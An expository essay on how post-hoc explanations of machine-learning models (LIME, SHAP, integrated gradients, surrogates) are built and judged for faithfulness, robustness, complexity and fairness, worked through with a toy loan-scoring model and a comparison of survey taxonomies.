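# Faithfulness, robustness, complexity and fairness as standards for post-hoc explanations of machine-learning models

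## What post-hoc explanations are and how they are made

A machine-learning model is a rule that a computer has fitted to examples. It takes in features, such as an applicant's income and debts or the pixels of a photograph, and outputs a prediction. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a prediction, or of the whole model, that a separate method produces after training. The most common form is the feature attribution, which gives each feature a number for how much it contributed to the output.

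People want post-hoc explanations because models now inform decisions that somebody has to justify. For example, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) point out in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* that a bank that declines an application because of a credit score needs to explain which parts of the credit record account for the score.

### Models that need no separate explanation

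Some models are short enough to read. Lundberg and Lee (2017) write in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself". Rudin (2018) gives an example in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, a model that predicts whether a person will be arrested within two years. It predicts arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. An algorithm called CORELS found these rules in data from Broward County, Florida, and anyone can apply them by hand.

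Other models are opaque, either because they are too complicated for anyone to follow or because their owner keeps them secret. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use for the same kind of prediction, needs more than 130 factors, and its vendor does not publish the formula. Rudin reports that COMPAS's error rates on the Broward County data are similar to those of the three rules.

The usual reason for accepting an opaque model is accuracy. A 2015 benchmark of 41 credit-scoring classifiers by Lessmann and colleagues, cited in *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026), found gains of 3 to 5 points of AUC for ensembles, which pool many smaller models. AUC measures how well a model ranks bad risks above good ones. Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy requires giving up readability, particularly when the data are tables of meaningful features, and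 newer results mostly support her for such data. In *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025) built readable models with only 10 features that performed comparably to an opaque benchmark on loan data. In *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026) came within 1.1 percentage points of a strong opaque model across 386 evaluations, using a predictor that computes a readable linear rule for each case. However, the predictor fits that rule to the opaque model's outputs and uses the opaque model's internal representations to pick similar cases, and the rule's coefficients do not explain how those cases were picked.

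Readable models also take effort to build. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested sixteen types of readable model on 216 tabular datasets and found that those which explicitly aim for a sparse structure take significantly longer to train. For images, it is much less clear what a readable model would look like, because a single pixel means nothing by itself. So people still use opaque models, and they use post-hoc methods to explain them.

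A readable model makes its predictions with the same rules or weights that a person reads. Post-hoc scores play no part in making a prediction, so they can be wrong about how the model made it.

### A loan model

A small example makes the methods easier to compare. Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with this model:

score = 2 × income − 1 × debt − 1.5 × group

The score is the log-odds of approval, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the model's predicted probability of approval. "Group" is 1 for members of one social group and 0 for everyone else, and using it in the model is itself a moral problem. Each feature measures the distance from a reference applicant, who therefore has 0 for every feature, a score of 0 and an approval probability of one half. In this example, the bank approves applicants who score above 0.

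Now take an applicant with income −1, debt +1 and group 1.

| Feature | Weight | Applicant's value | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 2 | −1 | −2 |
| Debt | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Group | −1.5 | 1 | −1.5 |
| Total | | | −4.5 |

A score of −4.5 corresponds to a probability of about 1.1 percent, and the bank declines. The last column is a feature attribution. Because this model is simple enough to read directly, we can check any method's answer against the right one.

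### Local surrogates: LIME

A surrogate model is a simple model that imitates a complex one. A local surrogate imitates the complex model only near one input, which is much easier. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) illustrates this with a winding boundary between two classes, where a straight line can closely follow a short stretch but not the whole boundary.

The best-known method of this kind is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*. It takes in one input and needs only the ability to run the model, with no view of its inside. It works as follows:

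1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels in an image.
2. Make many altered copies, each with a random selection of parts switched off. A switched-off word disappears, and a switched-off patch turns grey.
3. Run the model on every copy and record the outputs.
4. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original.
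5. Fit a linear model to the recorded outputs, using these weights and at most K parts (a limit that trades some accuracy of imitation for brevity).

LIME produces a short list of parts of the input, each with a positive or negative weight. In the LIME paper's medical example, a model predicts flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

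Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94 percent of the test posts. LIME's explanation of one prediction listed words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those belonged to the atheism class, so the classifier had learned an accidental pattern in the dataset.

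### Shapley values: SHAP

SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's method, uses a rule that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a joint payoff among players. In SHAP, the features are the players and the model's output is the payoff. The method starts with the reference applicant and substitutes the real applicant's values one at a time, recording how much each substitution changes the output. It does this for every possible order of the features, then averages the changes for each feature.

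Averaging matters because a feature's contribution often depends on the order in which features enter. The loan model is a plain sum in log-odds, so income moves the score by −2 whenever it enters, but the model is not a sum in probabilities, so the order changes income's contribution. If income enters first, it lowers the probability of approval from 50 percent to 11.9 percent, a fall of 38.1 points. If it enters last, after debt and group have lowered the probability to 7.6 percent, it lowers it by only 6.5 points more. Averaging over all six orders gives income −21.1 points, debt −11.3 and group −16.5, which add up to the total fall of 48.9.

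As a formula, the value of feature i among d features is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other features, v(S) is the output when only the features in S have their real values, and the factorials give the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. The values always add up to the difference between the output for the input and the starting output. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee show that the formula shrinks to weight × (value − average value). With the reference applicant in place of the average, that gives −2, −1 and −1.5.

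The number of sets doubles with every added feature. Sarpong and Commey (2026) put the practical limit for exact calculation at about 20 features in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. Beyond that, software samples some of the sets or uses the structure of particular models, such as decision trees. Lundberg and Lee also found a shortcut, since a regression like LIME's recovers the Shapley values if the altered copies get a particular set of weights instead of being weighted by closeness.

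SHAP takes a model, one input and a stand-in for absent features, and returns one number, called an attribution, for each feature. One way to choose the stand-in is to draw the absent values from the data without regard to the features that are present. This can produce impossible cases, such as a credit record whose balance and limit do not match its stated rate of use. Another way is to draw the values only from cases that resemble the input in the features that are present, which is harder to estimate. When features are correlated, the two methods give different attributions, and specialists disagree about which to prefer.

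### Gradients, integrated gradients and smoothed gradients

Gradient methods need more access because they use the model's derivatives. The gradient measures how fast the output changes as each feature changes slightly. For the loan model, it is 2, −1 and −1.5 for every applicant. These values are rates rather than contributions, so income has a gradient of +2 even though this applicant's low income lowered the score by 2. For an image, the gradients form a map with one value per pixel.

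Plain gradients fail to show a feature's importance where the model's output has levelled off. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) describe a model with one feature, whose output rises from 0 to 1 as the feature goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. When the feature is 2, the gradient is zero, although the feature is the only reason the output is 1.

Their remedy, integrated gradients, takes in the input x and a reference input x′, moves in a straight line from x′ to x, and averages the gradient along the way. It then multiplies the average by the distance that the feature has moved:

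IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

In the one-feature example, with 0 as the reference, the gradient is 1 for half the path from the reference to the input and 0 for the rest. Multiplying the average gradient of one half by the distance of 2 gives the feature a contribution of 1, the full change in output. As with Shapley values, the contributions add up to the difference between the outputs for the input and the reference. The loan model's gradient is constant, so the method again gives −2, −1 and −1.5. For real networks, the method needs 20 to 300 gradient calculations per input.

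Gradient maps of images tend to look speckled. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found that the gradient at one pixel fluctuated sharply when they changed an image too slightly for anyone to see. They proposed making noisy copies of the image and averaging their gradient maps. About 50 copies were enough, with noise of 10 to 20 percent of the range of pixel values. The averaged maps looked cleaner, but the researchers judged them by eye because they had no correct answer to compare them with. They acknowledged that the speckle might accurately reflect how the network works.

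### Global surrogates

A global surrogate is a readable model that approximates the whole of a complex model. It is built by running the complex model on a dataset and training the readable model on the resulting predictions instead of the true labels. *ReasonX* (2026), a tool that answers queries about models, trains a decision tree three levels deep on a neural network's predictions.

Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models*, approximate a complex model with two layers of if-then rules. Outer rules select a subgroup, such as patients over 50, and inner rules give the label the model assigns within it. Their method takes the data, the model's labels and a list of candidate conditions, and searches for a small set of rules that agrees with the model as often as possible. They tried it on a neural network trained to detect depression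 from the health records of about 33,000 people.

A surrogate can look just like Rudin's three rules, which are themselves the model, but it only imitates another model. A surrogate for the loan model might contain the rule "if income is below the reference and group is 1, decline". This rule would match the loan model's decision for most such applicants, but not for one whose income is slightly below the reference and who has almost no debt, whom the bank would approve.

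### Why most methods need a reference input

Sundararajan and colleagues compare attribution to blame. Blaming an outcome on a cause means comparing it with what would have happened without the cause, so someone has to decide what "without" means for a model. A word can be deleted from a text, but a person's income has to be replaced with some other value. LIME uses grey patches as the reference for comparison, SHAP uses stand-in values, and integrated gradients uses its starting point. Plain gradients and global surrogates need no reference because they do not divide one output into contributions.

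Common baselines are all zeros, the average input, a sample of real inputs or, for pictures, a blurred copy. Each has drawbacks. If zero stands for black, a method that multiplies by the pixel's value cannot highlight a black ball on a white background. The average of a large photo collection is a plain grey rectangle, which resembles none of the photos.

The choice of reference can change the explanation. If the loan model's reference applicant also belongs to group 1, with income and debt still at zero, the contributions become −2, −1 and 0. The explanation now gives group membership no contribution, although the model still subtracts 1.5 for it. Both lists of contributions are correct, but they compare the applicant with different references. Sarpong and Commey show that changing the reference can also divide the same total differently. For a model that multiplies two features, both equal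 to 1, the reference (0, 0) gives each feature half the credit, while (1, 0) gives all of it to the second.

The choice of comparison group can also change the explanation in realistic credit data. Sudjianto and Burakov simulated a declined applicant who had recently fallen badly behind on payments and was using 53 percent of the available revolving credit. When they compared the applicant with a broad sample of applicants who had just passed, the missed payments contributed most to the gap in scores. Use of revolving credit contributed most when they kept the same model and applicant but compared against passing applicants with more similar payment histories, who used 27 percent of their credit on average. Regulation B, the US rule on how lenders must treat applicants, describes several methods for selecting the reasons a lender gives. These include comparing the applicant with those at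 or slightly above the passing score and with all applicants, so a lender has some latitude in which reasons it reports.

### Four questions about an explanation

Suppose the declined applicant is told that the three contributions were −3, −1.5 and 0. These also add up to −4.5, so the list looks plausible, but it is false, and an applicant who believed it would not learn that group membership had counted. We can find the error here by checking the formula, but an opaque model has no such formula to check.

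A nearly identical applicant should get nearly the same list. Someone with income −1.01 should get −2.02 for income and the same numbers for everything else, and the loan model's attribution does this. With a more complicated model, two such applicants may get the same decision but quite different lists. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, note that people often assume an explanation carries over to cases they see as similar, and may misuse it when it doesn't carry over.

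Long attributions are also harder for readers to understand. Anyone can take in three numbers, but an attribution for a tool like COMPAS could contain more than 130. Ribeiro and colleagues think it unreasonable to expect people to understand a prediction to which hundreds or thousands of features contribute, even if they can inspect every weight.

Explanations may also be better for one group than for another. Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, imagine a diagnostic model that wrongly relies on details such as the hospital's name. The explanations for male patients show this, so doctors distrust the model and use their own judgement. The explanations for female patients are less accurate and point to fever and heart rate instead, so doctors trust those predictions and more women than men get a wrong diagnosis.

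## How surveys sort the properties of explanations

These four questions correspond to faithfulness, robustness, complexity and homogeneity, the four groups into which Subhash and colleagues sort the properties of explanations. Other researchers have listed three, six, seven or twelve properties, so it matters how Subhash and colleagues arrived at these groups.

### Where the four groups come from

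Varshini Subhash, Zixi Chen, Marton Havasi, Weiwei Pan and Finale Doshi-Velez picked out the papers about explanations from five years of ICML and NeurIPS, two leading machine-learning conferences. They followed the references to further work and listed the terms that authors used for properties of explanations. Then they searched Google Scholar for each term and collected the definitions. They presented a short version of their survey at a workshop in 2022. The enlarged version has 80 numbered equations, though some are training objectives or ways to compare two explanations.

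Authors write the same idea in different symbols, so the survey puts every formula into one notation, in which f is the model, x the input, x₀ the reference input and E(f, x) the explanation. The shared notation shows where two proposals coincide. For example, the infidelity measure that Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2019 is the error that LIME already minimises when it fits its linear model.

The survey concentrates on "computational properties", its term for properties that a formula can express. Almost all of these fall into the four groups.

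### What each group covers

Faithfulness is how well an explanation captures the way the model actually reaches its output. Subhash and colleagues want it because a person who believes an unfaithful explanation will draw wrong conclusions about the model and may act on them. How to measure it depends on the kind of explanation. Researchers can test a surrogate model by comparing its predictions with those of the original. A feature attribution makes no predictions, so researchers alter the features it ranks highest and see whether the model's output changes.

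Robustness is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. It matters because people may apply an explanation to a case it doesn't fit. It also matters for security, according to the survey, because someone could alter a medical scan too slightly for a doctor to notice, leaving the model's diagnosis the same but moving the highlighted area away from a malignant tumour. A global surrogate doesn't have this problem because it gives the same explanation for every input.

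Subhash and colleagues define complexity as the mental effort a reader needs to understand an explanation. They chose effort over size because they expect people to prefer and use explanations that require less of it. However, they concede that the formulas all measure size in some form, such as the number of features or the length of a set of rules. The formulas therefore don't fully measure complexity as defined.

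Homogeneity is whether another property, usually faithfulness, has the same value for different inputs. People are most interested in comparing inputs from different social groups, such as the male and female patients in Dai and colleagues' example.

### Other lists

In *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020) propose a shorter list: low sensitivity, high faithfulness and low complexity. Drawing on the philosophy of science, they argue that explanations should vary in proportion to changes in the thing explained, capture what is relevant, and leave out what isn't, because people cannot process much information at once.

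Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020), in *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, list simplicity, broadness (how widely an explanation applies) and fidelity. They found the first two in cognitive science and philosophy, but had to add fidelity themselves because philosophers who compare explanations usually assume that all of them are true.

Two of the lists come with software. *OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) presents a toolkit that scores explanation methods for faithfulness, stability and fairness. Quantus, an older toolkit by Hedström and colleagues, has six categories of measures: faithfulness, robustness, complexity, localization (whether the explanation points where a person would expect), randomization (whether it changes when the model's weights are scrambled) and axiomatic measures (whether it follows formal rules). *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025)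 adopts these categories for its review of models that combine several kinds of data.

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) has the longest list of properties. Nauta and colleagues searched titles at twelve conferences from 2014 to 2020 and found 606 papers, 361 of which introduced, applied or evaluated an explanation method. One in three of the papers that introduced a method supported it only with examples that looked convincing. To give researchers something better to test, the survey team drew twelve properties from the conceptual literature on good explanations.

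In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) reviewed 362 publications that proposed measures, merged the measures into 41 kinds and sorted them by seven properties. The table shows how the lists correspond to the four groups.

| List | Faithfulness | Robustness | Complexity | Homogeneity | No clear place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhatt and colleagues | faithfulness | low sensitivity | low complexity | | |
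| Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez | fidelity | | simplicity | | broadness |
| Agarwal and colleagues | faithfulness | stability | | fairness | |
| Quantus | faithfulness | robustness, randomization | complexity | | localization, axiomatic |
| Nauta and colleagues | correctness, completeness | continuity, consistency | compactness, covariate complexity | | contrastivity, composition, confidence, context, coherence, controllability |
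| Dembinsky and colleagues | fidelity | continuity, consistency | parsimony | | plausibility, coverage, efficiency |

Every row has an entry for faithfulness. Dembinsky and colleagues also tabulate 30 earlier reviews and list the properties used by 16 of them. Fourteen of the 16 include faithfulness, fidelity or correctness. Nine include robustness, stability or continuity, and nine include complexity or a similar property such as sparsity. The 16 reviews are not independent, since some took their lists from others, but the order is clear enough. None of the 16 has an entry for equal quality across groups. Even OpenXAI is listed with only faithfulness and stability.

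Some lists split properties that the four-group scheme combines. Nauta and colleagues separate correctness ("nothing but the truth") from completeness ("the whole truth"). An explanation of the loan decision that gave only the −2 for income would be correct but incomplete. Dembinsky and colleagues combine the two properties because they are hard to measure separately and a failure of either gives a false picture of the model.

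Nauta and colleagues also distinguish compactness, the size of an explanation, from covariate complexity, how hard its features are to understand. The distinction seems worth keeping, because an explanation that lists three obscure financial ratios would score well on a measure that counts features, even though most loan applicants couldn't follow it.

Consistency is hard to classify. It requires the same input to get the same explanation every time, whereas robustness concerns inputs that differ slightly. LIME makes its altered copies at random, so two runs can give the same applicant different lists. A test that compares neighbouring applicants might detect this variation, but it would not show whether it came from differences between the applicants or from the method's randomness.

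### What the four groups leave out

In the table, six of the twelve properties fit into three of Subhash and colleagues' four groups, and the other six have no clear place. This is weaker support than they suggest when they write that precise definitions allowed them to unify the twelve properties into four. The fourth group, homogeneity, corresponds to none of the twelve because Nauta and colleagues declared fairness out of scope.

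Several of the six properties concern the reader or the presentation. Context is whether the explanation suits the user's needs, controllability is whether the user can interact with it, and composition is its format. Subhash and colleagues accept that these human-centred properties matter but say that only user studies can truly measure them. Coherence, which is agreement with what people already believe, is different because Subhash and colleagues deny that plausibility is a useful property of an explanation at all.

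Some properties are missing for reasons other than the lack of a formula. Subhash and colleagues set aside privacy and uncertainty (how sure the model is of its output) because other fields have already organised the measures for them. Privacy is relevant because explanations can leak information about the people in the training data, and those that consist of training examples are inherently not private. The survey also sets aside translucence, which is whether an explanation makes its own limits clear. These exclusions are a reasonable way to limit a survey, but Subhash and colleagues criticise Nauta and colleagues for excluding privacy and then give it only a few sentences themselves. The four groups are what remained after these choices, so they do not cover everything that can be good about an explanation.

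Actionability has no group either. An explanation is actionable if it gives the person something to do, such as paying off a debt before applying again. Subhash and colleagues connect this to faithfulness, because an applicant who changes a listed feature needs the output to change as well. But a faithful explanation may still not be actionable, for example if it attributes a loss of 1.5 points to group membership, which the applicant cannot change.

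### Confusing terms

Part of the reason for the survey was that authors name the same property differently and reuse the same name for different properties. The property that Bhatt and colleagues call low sensitivity is called stability in OpenXAI and continuity by Nauta and colleagues. Subhash and colleagues say that some papers call it fidelity, a term nearly everyone else uses for faithfulness. Their own survey treats "robustness" and "sensitivity" as two names for one property, although a robust explanation has low sensitivity.

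"Completeness" has at least three meanings:

- For Nauta and colleagues, it is how much of the model's behaviour the explanation covers.
- In some work on feature attributions, it means that the contributions add up to the change in the model's output, as Shapley values and integrated gradients do.
- Yeh and colleagues used it for explanations built from concepts, such as "striped" or "has wheels". There it measures how much of the model's accuracy survives when only the concepts are available.

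The false list for the declined applicant, −3, −1.5 and 0, is complete in the second sense because it adds up to −4.5, yet every contribution in it is wrong. It is incomplete in the first sense because it hides the role of group membership.

Papers use "sensitivity" just as inconsistently. Bhatt and colleagues use it to mean how much an explanation changes between neighbouring inputs. Ancona and colleagues introduced a test of faithfulness called sensitivity-n, which checks whether the contributions of any n features add up to the effect of removing those features. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez use "non-sensitivity" in both ways in one paper. They first define it as an explanation's robustness to unimportant details. Two pages later, they define it as the number of features that affect the model but get no weight in the explanation, or the reverse, with a lower count being better.

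Subset-robustness, despite its name, also measures faithfulness. Hsieh and colleagues take the features that an explanation ranks highest and look for the smallest change to them that flips the model's classification. If those features matter to the model, a small change is enough, so a good explanation gets a low robustness score.

Sorting the formulas has not removed all the confusion. In their survey, Subhash and colleagues classify one measure of the instability of a model's coefficients as a measure of complexity, because its inventors introduced it that way, but later remark that it really measures sensitivity. They also divide the tests for attributions into those that catch false positives (unimportant features listed as important) and those that catch false negatives (important features left out), but they pair "necessity" with false positives in one subsection and with false negatives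 in the next. So when a paper reports that a method is robust or complete, readers need to check the formula to be sure what was measured.

### Changes to the input and changes to the model

More seriously, the robustness group contains tests with opposite goals. A tiny change in the applicant's income should hardly change the explanation. But if the bank retrains the model and the weight on group membership goes from −1.5 to 0, the explanation should change, because the applicant's group no longer affects the score. A method that still reports −1.5 fails this second kind of test.

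Adebayo and colleagues tested this on image classifiers in 2018, in experiments that Subhash and colleagues describe. They compared a trained network's explanation with the same network's explanation after replacing its weights with random numbers. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so the two explanations ought to look very different. They also trained a second network on shuffled labels. SmoothGrad's maps changed a good deal, as they should. The maps from integrated gradients and some other methods were visually ambiguous, and could mislead someone who did not know that the labels were random. One suspected reason is that some methods act partly as edge detectors, which trace the outlines in a picture regardless of what the network has learned.

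Subhash and colleagues classify this test under robustness because, like the other robustness tests, it measures a distance between two explanations. But a small distance, which is good when the input has changed slightly, is bad when the weights are random. The test would fit better under faithfulness, since an explanation that ignores the model's weights can hardly be true of the model. Subhash and colleagues come close to this view when they note that sensitivity to the training labels increases faithfulness.

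Explanations should sometimes stay stable even when the model changes. Someone who wants to hide how a model works can adjust its weights so that its predictions stay accurate but its explanations mislead, as Heo and colleagues showed for image classifiers. Users want explanations that resist such an attack, so whether stability is good after a change to the model depends on who made the change and why.

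Bhatt and colleagues' principle that explanations should vary in proportion to what they explain accounts for most of these cases. Under this principle, explanations should change little when the model treats two applicants alike, and substantially when the reasons for its decisions differ. Low sensitivity to the input follows from the principle in ordinary cases, but sensitivity should not be reduced without limit, since a method that gave every applicant the same list would have a sensitivity of zero.

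### Homogeneity as a property of other properties

Homogeneity, unlike the other three properties, can only be measured by comparing some other property across groups, such as the faithfulness of explanations for men and for women. Subhash and colleagues make this point, and their definition allows any property to be compared, although nearly all existing formulas compare faithfulness.

In OpenXAI, Agarwal and colleagues have no separate measure of fairness and instead assess it using their eight measures of faithfulness and three of stability. Following Dai and colleagues, they average each of the eleven scores separately for the majority and minority groups, and treat a large difference between the two averages as evidence of unfairness. The same procedure would work for complexity, and would show whether one group tends to get longer explanations.

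The gap in faithfulness between groups is worth reporting, but only next to the level of faithfulness in each group. Suppose a method's contributions for the loan model are off by 0.8 on average for members of a group that makes up a tenth of applicants, and by 0.1 for everyone else. The average error over all applicants is only 0.17, which hides the gap of 0.7. A second method that is off by 0.8 for everyone has no gap and is therefore perfectly homogeneous, but it is worse than the first for most applicants and no better for the rest.

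Dembinsky and colleagues leave fairness out of their seven properties on the grounds that it concerns the model's behaviour rather than the explanation. That reasoning applies to whether a bank's model discriminates, but not to homogeneity, because a method can explain a model's decisions better for one group than for another even when the model treats both groups identically.

The survey describes homogeneity as robustness to a change of group membership, but the formulas it lists for homogeneity compare the explanations for real men with those for real women, who also differ in many other ways. Under robustness, the survey lists a different test, which changes only the sex in one person's record and checks how the explanation changes. Questions of fairness therefore appear in two of the four groups.

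It would be more accurate to list three properties, faithfulness, robustness and complexity, and to treat fairness as a comparison of each one between groups. That comparison is still worth making, because with only an average, nobody would have noticed the applicants whose explanations were off by 0.8.

### The case for a short list

Subhash and colleagues defend their list mainly on the grounds that it is useful. Trials with people are expensive, and there are many explanation methods. If researchers know which properties a task requires, they can compute those properties first and test only the promising methods with people. This works only if there are few properties and everyone defines them the same way.

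The requirements differ by task. A loan applicant who wants to know what to change needs a list with no false entries, and probably a short one. A scientist studying a model that predicts how proteins interact may prefer a long list with some false entries, which she can discard, to one that omits a real discovery. The survey does not rank the properties for all purposes, and a single overall grade would help neither person much.

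Some evidence also suggests that the properties measure different things. Agarwal and colleagues tested methods on logistic regression models, which are simple enough that the correct explanation is known. SmoothGrad matched the correct explanations almost perfectly on every dataset, and on faithfulness alone it would have rated equal to integrated gradients. But on stability, measured on a logarithmic scale where lower is better, SmoothGrad scored roughly 10 to 15, in the same range as random numbers, while integrated gradients averaged about 2.

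Dembinsky and colleagues object that short lists tend to omit important aspects of quality. They also think it is a mistake to assign each measure to exactly one property, so they let a measure count towards several. Their seven properties include coverage, which is whether the method can explain every case, and efficiency, which includes how long it takes. Both would matter to a bank that has to explain thousands of refusals a day, but Dembinsky and colleagues regard them as a bonus. They also warn against judging a method by any single property. A method that names the same concept as the reason for every prediction is perfectly consistent, continuous and brief, but its explanations are very unlikely to be true of the model.

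## The case for faithfulness as the first requirement

The simplest argument for putting faithfulness first is that the other merits can make a false explanation more harmful. The false list for the declined loan applicant, −3, −1.5 and 0, is easier to believe because it is short. If similar applicants got similar lists, there would be one less sign that something is wrong.

### Convincing but false explanations

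Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation looks to people. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible case here, since the judge's belief has legal consequences. An absurd explanation would at least put the judge on guard. Subhash and colleagues add that partial information can mislead people in the same way as incorrect information.

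An explanation can help people make better decisions without showing how the model reached its answers, so better decisions are not enough to justify an explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an invented system that highlights words in a text. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. People find the content words more convincing, so they trust the model more when it is right and make better decisions. Yet the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers, so a judge who wants to know the model's reasons learns nothing from them. The system helps people only by signalling how likely the model is to be right, and a plain confidence figure could do that without misinforming anyone.

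People also can't judge faithfulness by inspection, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so wouldn't need an explanation. For the same reason, Jacovi and Goldberg reject tests that compare an explanation with the reasons a person would give. For example, a faithful explanation of the newsgroup classifier that relied on the word "Posting" disagrees with any sensible person's reasons, and the developer needs to see that disagreement.

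Faithfulness is not enough by itself. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, point out that an explanation which merely repeats the model's prediction is perfectly faithful but useless. The argument for putting faithfulness first supports the narrower claim that an explanation which is untrue of the model fails as an explanation, whatever its other merits.

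### Rudin's argument against post-hoc explanation

Rudin starts from the same premise and concludes that people should not use post-hoc explanations for high-stakes decisions. If an explanation matched the original model completely, she argues, it would equal the model, and nobody would need the original. So any explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that matches the model 90 percent of the time is wrong 10 percent of the time, and a reader who can't tell which cases it is wrong about can't rely on it for any case. Without a trustworthy explanation, the reader has no good grounds for trusting the model either.

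She also argues that an explanation can match a model's predictions and still misdescribe how the model makes them. Most models that predict rearrest use age and criminal history but not race. Both features correlate with race in the data Rudin has worked with, so a surrogate model could predict the outputs fairly accurately from race and produce the explanation "This person is predicted to be arrested because they are black", which would be false because the original model does not use race. She thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race had an effect, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, and it may not depend on race beyond race's correlations with age and criminal history. Rudin would rather call such surrogates "summaries of predictions" than explanations.

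Her first argument is strongest against global surrogates, which make a claim about every case. An attribution concerns one case, so it can be exactly right without being able to replace the model. The list −2, −1 and −1.5 correctly accounts for one applicant's score, and it would still do so if the bank's model used another rule for very different applicants.

Calling an explanation "untrustworthy" because it is "wrong 10 percent of the time" is also justified only if nobody can locate the errors. Jacovi and Goldberg agree that perfect faithfulness, which they call a "unicorn", is out of reach because an explanation simplifies the model and so loses information. But they conclude that researchers should measure degrees of faithfulness. A method might be faithful enough for classifying film reviews but not for answering questions, or faithful for some regions of the input but not for others.

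They also refuse to exempt models that are supposed to be readable by design. Many researchers treated attention weights, which set how much each word counts in some language-processing networks, as a built-in explanation until later work cast doubt on this. The warning applies to models that people call interpretable only because of how they are built, not to Rudin's three rules for predicting arrest, which a person can apply by hand and check against the output.

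The practical part of Rudin's argument still holds. Anyone who relies on a post-hoc explanation in a serious case needs a way to find out how faithful it is without already knowing the right answer.

### Six measures of faithfulness

The usual measures for feature attributions all compare the model's outputs before and after a change to the input. They differ in what they change and in what counts as success.

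Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define infidelity as the average squared error of the explanation's predictions about such changes:

infidelity = E[ (I · φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))² ]

Here I is the perturbation, the amount the researcher subtracts from each feature, and E is the average over many perturbations. The explanation φ holds a rate for each feature, so I · φ is the predicted change in output, and f(x) − f(x − I) is the actual change. A lower value is better.

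In the loan model, the false list implies rates of 3, −1.5 and 0. If we move the applicant's features back to the reference one at a time, the false list predicts changes of −3, −1.5 and 0, while the real changes are −2, −1 and −1.5. The squared errors are 1, 0.25 and 2.25, which average 1.17. The true list scores 0. But if the only perturbation moves all three features back together, the false list also scores 0, because its predicted changes add up to the correct total of −4.5.

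A researcher's choice of perturbations largely determines which explanation has the lowest infidelity. Yeh and colleagues proved that several well-known methods each minimise infidelity for some choice of perturbations. The best explanation approaches the gradient when the perturbations are tiny changes to single features, and gives the Shapley values when they switch off random sets of features, weighted in a particular way. When the perturbation is a single jump to the reference input, any explanation whose contributions add up correctly is optimal. They present this as a way to unify existing methods and design new ones. For images, they remove square patches, because removing a single pixel loses little information when its neighbours are still there.

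Faithfulness correlation, from Bhatt and colleagues, compares sets of features of a fixed size. For each set S, the researcher adds up the contributions of its features, sets those features to their reference values, and records the change in output. The score is the correlation between the two:

faithfulness = corr over S ( Σᵢ∈S φᵢ , f(x) − f(x with S at reference) )

There are usually too many sets to try, so Bhatt and colleagues draw a random sample and accept that the estimate may be inaccurate. With sets of one feature, the true list for the loan applicant scores 1 and the false list scores 0.5. A third list, with every true contribution doubled (−4, −2 and −3), also scores 1, because doubling every value doesn't change the correlation. On infidelity, with one feature moved at a time, the doubled list scores 2.42, worse than the false list's 1.17. The two measures rank the doubled and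 false lists in opposite orders, even for a model that anyone can read. The doubled list would probably serve an applicant better, because it overstates every contribution but still shows the role of group membership.

Two further measures apply when the explanation picks out a set of features, such as sentences in a text. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets, define them as follows, where p is the probability that the model gives to its original answer and R is the selected set:

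comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without R)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(R alone)

Suppose an explanation picks three sentences as the reason that a model classified a film review as positive. Comprehensiveness measures how much the model's confidence falls when a researcher deletes those sentences. A large drop is good because it suggests that the model used them. Sufficiency measures how much confidence falls when the researcher deletes everything else, so a low score is better because it suggests that the three sentences were enough to support the answer.

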